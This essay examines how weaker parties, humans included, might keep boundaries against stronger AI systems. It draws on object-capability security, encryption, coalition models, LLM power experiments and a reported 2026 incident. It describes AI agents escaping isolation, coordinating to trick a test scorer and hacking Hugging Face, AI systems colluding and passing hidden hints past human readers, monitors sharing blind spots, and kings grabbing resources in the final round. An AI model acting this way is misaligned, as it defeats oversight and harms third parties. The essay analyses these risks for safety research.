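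A fisher in Alanya who cheated for a week got a few extra fish, but a party that cheats in a race between fast-growing economies gains much more. If one party doubled in size every six months while its rival stood still, it would be four times as large after a year and a thousand times as large after five. Even if it started at a tenth of its rival's size, it would catch up in about 20 months. The others would have to notice and respond well before then, while they could still stop it.

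## What could hold a boundary against a stronger agent

If one party breaks a limit on growth and the others notice too late, something else has to keep it out of their homes, computers and bodies. As Carlsmith reads Eliezer Yudkowsky's picture of the future, either hard power or ethics can make a boundary hold. Yudkowsky expects AI systems to have all of the power and none of the ethics, so no boundary would stop them.

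Hard power includes more than the strength to win a fight. A good lock can keep out a burglar who is much stronger than the owner, and several weak neighbours can together resist a strong one. If both defences fail, the weaker party has to hope that the stronger one chooses to hold back.

### What a program can't reach

Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Gaming the Future*, works on computer security based on "object capabilities". On an ordinary computer, a program usually has all the permissions of the person who started it, so a word processor opened to write a letter could also read your tax records. In an object-capability system, a program can use only what it holds a reference to. Apart from the references it starts with or gets by creating something itself, it can get a reference only from another program that already has one. The word processor would receive a reference to the letter and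 nothing else, so it would have no way to request your tax records.

The *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* describes an agent's boundary as two abilities that only the agent has, to observe certain things and to control them. These resemble permissions to read a file and to change it. In Critch's terms, denying a program permission to read your files limits exfiltration, and denying it permission to change them limits infiltration.

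Greater intelligence doesn't give a program more references, which is why the Foresight Institute's book expresses hope for computer security that doesn't depend on how intelligent the attacker is. According to the compilation, Miller thinks AI safety has little to do with artificial intelligence as such. He sees the underlying problem as a gross imbalance of power, and the remedy as good security rather than a world without threats.

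For this to work, the software that enforces the rule must have no errors an attacker could exploit. The book's example is seL4, a small operating-system core. Its developers have proved mathematically that the code does what its specification requires, but the proof assumes that the hardware works correctly. People also have to hand out references sparingly. If your bank's payment program has access to your account and obeys requests from anyone, a thief can use the program to take your money without having access to the account himself.

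Encryption can protect information even after an attacker has copied it, and the arithmetic strongly favours the defender. A 128-bit key is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would take about five trillion years, on average, to find the right one. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so if the attacker builds a thousand such machines, the defender can cancel the advantage by adding ten bits, which multiplies the possibilities by 1,024.

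That calculation assumes the attacker has to guess the key. Nobody has proved that commonly used ciphers have no mathematical shortcut, and an AI system much better at mathematics than any human might find one. The owner must also keep the key secret.

Encryption can let parties cooperate without opening their boundaries. A Foresight Institute book describes a proposal by Andrew Trask in which Alice encrypts a neural network and sends it to Bob, who trains it on his own data but can't copy it. Alice then decrypts the result, encrypts it again with a different key and sends it to Carol, who trains it on her data. Alice keeps control of her network, and Bob and Carol keep control of their data. According to the book, this is still too expensive to do on a large scale.

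Neither kind of protection extends beyond the computer. An agent with robots could carry off the machine, cut its power or threaten the person who knows the password. It could also persuade that person to hand over the password, and the computer would then treat the intruder as a legitimate user. In its book, the Foresight Institute accepts the point about physical force. It regards cyber security as the main concern while AI systems have no machinery for acting on the physical world, but argues that once they control such machinery, they have to keep one another in check.

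### Defence against a richer neighbour

Drexler needs a stronger claim, because his argument from abundance concerns territory and factories as well as data. He asserts that "defensive stability can be established despite asymmetric resource distribution", so one party's wealth need not threaten another's safety. He leaves the supporting argument out of his article and says the topic needs more investigation.

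A simple model gives an idea of what the claim requires. Let *r* be the amount an attacker must spend to overcome one unit of defence. If A spends *a* on attack and B spends *b* on defence, B is safe when

*r* × *b* > *a*.

Suppose A owns 1,000 units and puts 10% of them into weapons, while B owns 1 unit and puts 20% of it into defence. B is safe only if *r*, the number of units of weapons that one unit of defence can withstand, is more than 500. Encryption easily exceeds that ratio. It is hard to think of a way to protect crops, power stations or human bodies that comes close.

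For some weapons *r* may even be below 1. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that tiny self-copying machines that ignore boundaries would be much easier to build than machines that respect boundaries, or than defences that could stop the ones that don't.

A reader of researcher Nora Ammann's post *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* paraphrases Drexler's answer to this kind of worry. Whether a defence holds depends on how much attack and defence the parties build, so the relative cost of the two isn't decisive. States limit their defences partly because rivals may mistake them for preparations to attack. If everyone could verify what everyone else was building, a state could prove that its new equipment was purely defensive and build as much as it needed. Even if stopping each unit of attack takes three units of defence, 30 units of defence are enough against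 a neighbour that demonstrably has only 9 units of weapons.

Inspections would help moderately unequal parties, but a party with 1 unit of resources can't spend 30. The stronger party also has to admit the inspectors, and if it is already strong enough to refuse, it may see no reason to agree. So the parties would have to set up inspections before the gap became large. Some attacks may take so few resources that defending against them isn't feasible, in which case the parties would need to restrain themselves, prevent the technology or accept a central authority.

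Ammann, in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, guesses that the world favours defence for a different reason. The universe is so large that a powerful agent may use fewer resources by expanding into empty space than by fighting over Earth. Another reader replied that algae grow into contested water even when there is open water elsewhere, and into the open water too. Ammann's point applies to an agent that must choose between fighting and expanding, but an agent that can copy itself may be able to do both.

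### When the weak band together

Allies may protect a party too weak to defend itself. Ammann, who wrote the post with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, proposes coalitions of humans and AI systems that share the gains from cooperation and invest part of those gains in common defences. The aim is to make joining a coalition more attractive than attacking it, even for an AI system much more powerful than any individual human.

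Suppose agent A has a strength of 50 and its ten neighbours have 8 each. A side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the combined strength of everyone fighting. A is considering an attack on one neighbour. It would take the neighbour's 8 units of resources if it won and lose 10 units of its own if it lost.

| Neighbours that resist | A's chance of winning | A's average gain |
|---|---|---|
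| 1 | 86% | 5.5 |
| 4 | 61% | 1.0 |
| 6 | 51% | −0.8 |
| 10 | 38% | −3.1 |

A should leave the victim alone if it expects six or more neighbours to resist. This can work without a fight, even if each neighbour is weaker than A. But each would rather let the others fight, and if A expects most of them to stay out, the coalition won't deter it.

The neighbours do have a selfish reason to help early. If A takes over two of them and adds their strength to its own, it will have 66 to the other eight's combined 64. A would then be stronger than the coalition even if all eight joined.

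Joint resistance also has a limit. If A starts with a strength of 100, resistance by all ten neighbours reduces its chance of winning to 56%, exactly its break-even point. Any stronger attacker would expect to gain by attacking. Ammann accepts this limit and says the plan fails against an actor with a "decisive strategic advantage".

A might grow more slowly because an AI system that builds a more capable successor can't be sure the successor will share its goals. Ammann suggests that such a system might prefer better tools and cooperation to rewriting itself. But Byrnes points out that an AI system can gain allies without winning anyone over, by seizing more chips and running more copies of itself. The copies presumably want the same thing from the start, whereas a coalition has to keep its members satisfied.

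### AI systems as guards

*Gaming the Future* applies the same reasoning to AI systems. The Foresight Institute quotes Drexler's suggestion from the 1980s that AI systems could control other AI systems, much as institutions control other institutions, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who expected a great many AI systems to work to stop the occasional bad one. The book's reason for optimism is that each system would be a small part of a large economy and would get more from other systems' work than it could produce alone. Each would therefore have an interest in defending the rules that make this possible.

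The book recommends combining several kinds of control, since each has weaknesses. You can choose an agent carefully, inspect how it works, restrict what it may do, reward it for cooperating and monitor the results. An agent may still profit from misbehaving under security restrictions, so someone has to examine its incentives too.

The extra checks help more if they fail independently. If each of three monitors misses 20% of violations and their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss the same violation only 0.8% of the time. If the monitors are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they all miss the same 20%. If they have a reason to side with the system they are watching, adding monitors may not help at all.

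### When the strong band together

Fairly small differences in strength can determine whether strong agents protect a weak party or divide up its property. For example, if two AI systems have strengths of 45 and 35 and a human population has 15, the weaker system and the humans together have 50, more than the stronger system. The weaker system therefore has a reason to keep the humans alive and independent. If the humans' strength falls to 5, the alliance has only 40, less than the stronger system's 45. The weaker system might then do better by helping the stronger one take what the humans have.

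To collude, the two systems must trust each other not to cheat, which may be easier for them than for people, who can't read each other's minds. In its book, the Foresight Institute notes that AI systems could examine each other's source code and prove how the other would respond to an offer. It cites research by Critch and colleagues suggesting that such agents might cooperate where we would normally expect them not to. The Institute welcomes the new institutions this might make possible but warns that AI systems might use the same ability to out-cooperate humans.

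It isn't obvious how a system could prove that it runs the code it reveals. Two systems might avoid this problem by jointly building a third to enforce their deal. A reader of Ammann's post cites an example from the forecast *AI 2027*, in which an American and a Chinese superintelligence together design Consensus-1, an AI whose first priority is to uphold their treaty. Such a treaty might protect humans, but only if at least one of the systems that negotiated it wanted it to.

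Humans might not notice the collusion. In an experiment by De Witt and colleagues that the book describes, an AI system had bad news about Microsoft that it wasn't supposed to reveal, but it was allowed to talk about the weather. When asked whether to invest in the company, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, which meant little to human readers. A second AI system understood the hint and changed its investment advice.

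Davidad's list of core AI safety problems, quoted in the compilation, includes the claim that humans "cannot be first-class parties to a superintelligence values handshake". A values handshake is a deal in which agents with different goals agree to pursue a compromise instead of fighting. Humans presumably couldn't take a full part in one because they can't prove how they will behave by showing their source code, and they might not understand what they were agreeing to.

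His Open Agency Architecture avoids the handshake, because people would take only safety-checked plans from isolated systems. But it protects people only if every developer with a sufficiently powerful system follows it, or if those who do can stop the others.

Ammann, drawing on work by Beren Millidge, mentions some reasons why strong systems might still spare the weak. Caring for weaker agents could show other AI systems that a system is a good partner, and existing property rights could be a convenient starting point for AI systems' dealings with each other. The signalling argument works if AI systems see humans as members of the same group. If they see us the way most people see farm animals, mistreating us may not affect a system's reputation.

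### Restraint by choice

Yudkowsky accepts that a strong agent can hold back. Carlsmith recalls an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by extremely slow aliens whose society he wanted to change. Yudkowsky granted that Fridman was presumably too nice to slaughter all the aliens while escaping. But he thinks this niceness is specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and that AI systems won't have it by default in any form we would like.

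He has also argued that experience corrects an agent's false beliefs but not its bad goals. If an agent has a wrong theory of bridges, its bridge will fall down, but nothing comparable happens to an agent with bad goals. So training could make a system very capable without making it kind.

Adding explicit prohibitions may not solve the problem. As Carlsmith understands him, Yudkowsky expects a capable system to look for the "nearest unblocked neighbor" of whatever it isn't allowed to do. An AI forbidden to enter your house might buy the only road to it. This is a serious difficulty for any ethic based on boundaries, because most of its rules are prohibitions.

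Carlsmith says only that Yudkowsky may be right about whether AI systems will be nice. He is more interested in what niceness is, and he argues that a nice agent gives some weight to other agents' preferences for their own sake. If aliens don't want to die, for example, a nice agent treats that in itself as a reason not to kill them. Such an agent would keep some regard for its neighbours after they stopped being useful, which trade and deterrence can't guarantee.

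He also thinks such values may be more powerful than they look. Many European scientists, including Germans, worked on the Manhattan Project rather than for the Nazis, and he suspects this had a lot to do with which side was nicer. He grants that these benefits depend largely on the parties having comparable power, but he thinks humans and AI systems may pass through important stages in which neither can count on dominating the other. Decent treatment during those stages might win AI systems over to a fair arrangement, though it wouldn't by itself hold them to it later.

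Byrnes replies more directly to the idea that very capable agents must be ruthless. He thinks an AI system could care enough about results to invent technology and improve itself, and still have lasting preferences about following norms. He points out that plenty of ambitious people keep their promises when nobody is watching. I find this convincing evidence that such agents are possible, but it doesn't show that developers will know how to build them or how to distinguish them from agents that behave well only because they are still weak.

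### Kings and peasants

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave when some have more power than others. An early platform, GovSim (2024), gave every agent the same power. As *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes it, the agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or an environment they can pollute. Each agent privately decides how much to take, and then they can talk. They succeed if the resource lasts.

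*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) added a ruler. Four copies of the same language model share a pool that starts at $120, for up to 12 rounds. Three can each take up to $30 per round, in steps of $3. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. In each round an agent scores a third of what it took plus a quarter of what was left. An agent that takes another $3 therefore gains 1 point and loses 0.75, while the group as a whole loses a net 2.

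The versions of the game differ in what the fourth agent can do. Borah ran each version five times with each model. The table adds up the results for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and Llama-3.3-70B.

| Fourth agent | Special powers | Runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | None | 27 of 30 |
| Boss | Sees what the others took, then takes up to $30 | 14 of 30 |
| King | Sees what the others took, then takes as much as it likes | 7 of 30 |
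| King who can lie | Also tells the others how big the pool is | 4 of 30 |

Across the eleven models Borah tested, the pool tended to collapse sooner when the ruler took a larger share of what was left (correlation of −0.86).

Many of these kings also did badly for themselves, so their behavior looks more like short-sightedness than a clever abuse of power. If all four agents take $15 per round, the pool stays at $120 and each earns 20 points a round, or 240 over the whole game. If the king instead takes the remaining $75 in the first round, it earns 25 points and the game ends. GPT-4o-mini's king took an average of 96% of what was left, and its pool lasted one round.

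The more successful kings aren't entirely reassuring either. In the surviving runs that Borah plots for GPT-4o and o3, the king took very little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one, when it had no future income to protect. A purely self-interested agent would do the same. A more capable model might therefore behave better only while it needs the others.

Fixed limits seem to have helped some models. With GPT-5, the pool survived in all five runs when the rules limited the boss to $30, but in none when a king could take everything. But two of the six models lost the pool in every run with a boss, so the limit wasn't enough by itself.

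The ruler in Borah's game is no smarter than its subjects, but other experiments pair models of different ability. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) had models negotiate over how to divide a sum of money. Gemini 2.5 Pro received an average payoff of 83.35 when it made the proposals to the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini. Stronger models generally did well at the expense of weaker ones.

Models don't always notice that they have an advantage. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models negotiated a price. Researchers told them how good each side's alternatives were and how much time pressure each side faced. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices. Models tended to concede more when they were strong and less when they were weak, the opposite of the strategy recommended in bargaining theory. An agent that doesn't use its power because it hasn't noticed the advantage isn't showing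 restraint, and better models may stop making that mistake.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents crossed a boundary outside the laboratory. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to its servers.

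Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. The agents understood that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but they joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

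Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, to gather information for the others. Other agents recruited volunteers that were close to the end of their budgets. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. These agents evidently had some regard for fellow agents, but not for the company they were attacking.

In the incident, the barriers between the agents failed because they all had access to a shared service that nobody had designed to keep its users apart. A formal boundary is no use if an ordinary permission provides a way around it. But the attackers could be stopped, and Hugging Face eventually cut them off on 13 July.

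The agents also did little to check one another. Of the 533 that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. At least one agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out, but its refusal didn't stop the rest. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model that OpenAI hadn't intended to release, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Gaming the Future* relies on systems with different goals, but these agents were almost identical and had the same goal. So this is good evidence against using copies of a model to police each other, but weaker evidence against the book's proposal.

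The investigation also tested AI systems as guards. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. Its analysis often adopted the agents' point of view. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

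The 90% figure describes only agents that had already escaped their isolation and spent hours with a group devoted to cheating. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never joined that group. An OpenAI researcher said the agents' training had rewarded collaboration in certain cases, which might explain why they were so willing to accept assignments from one another. The investigators had six days on site and could examine only a limited period. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

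Even with these reservations, the incident shows that current AI systems can recognise a boundary, understand that they shouldn't cross it, and cross it anyway for a test score. Understanding a boundary therefore does not guarantee that they will respect it. The incident also shows that they can organise on a large scale without anyone telling them to.

It reveals much less about how a far stronger system would behave. These agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigation didn't examine whether they would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. OpenAI could still shut them down, and afterwards it deactivated the main model. A system that nobody could shut down would face different incentives and might have been trained quite differently. If such a system behaved well in tests while it was still weak, its developers would have to work out whether it respected other people's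 boundaries or was waiting until it was strong enough to ignore them, as the kings in Borah's game wait for the last round.
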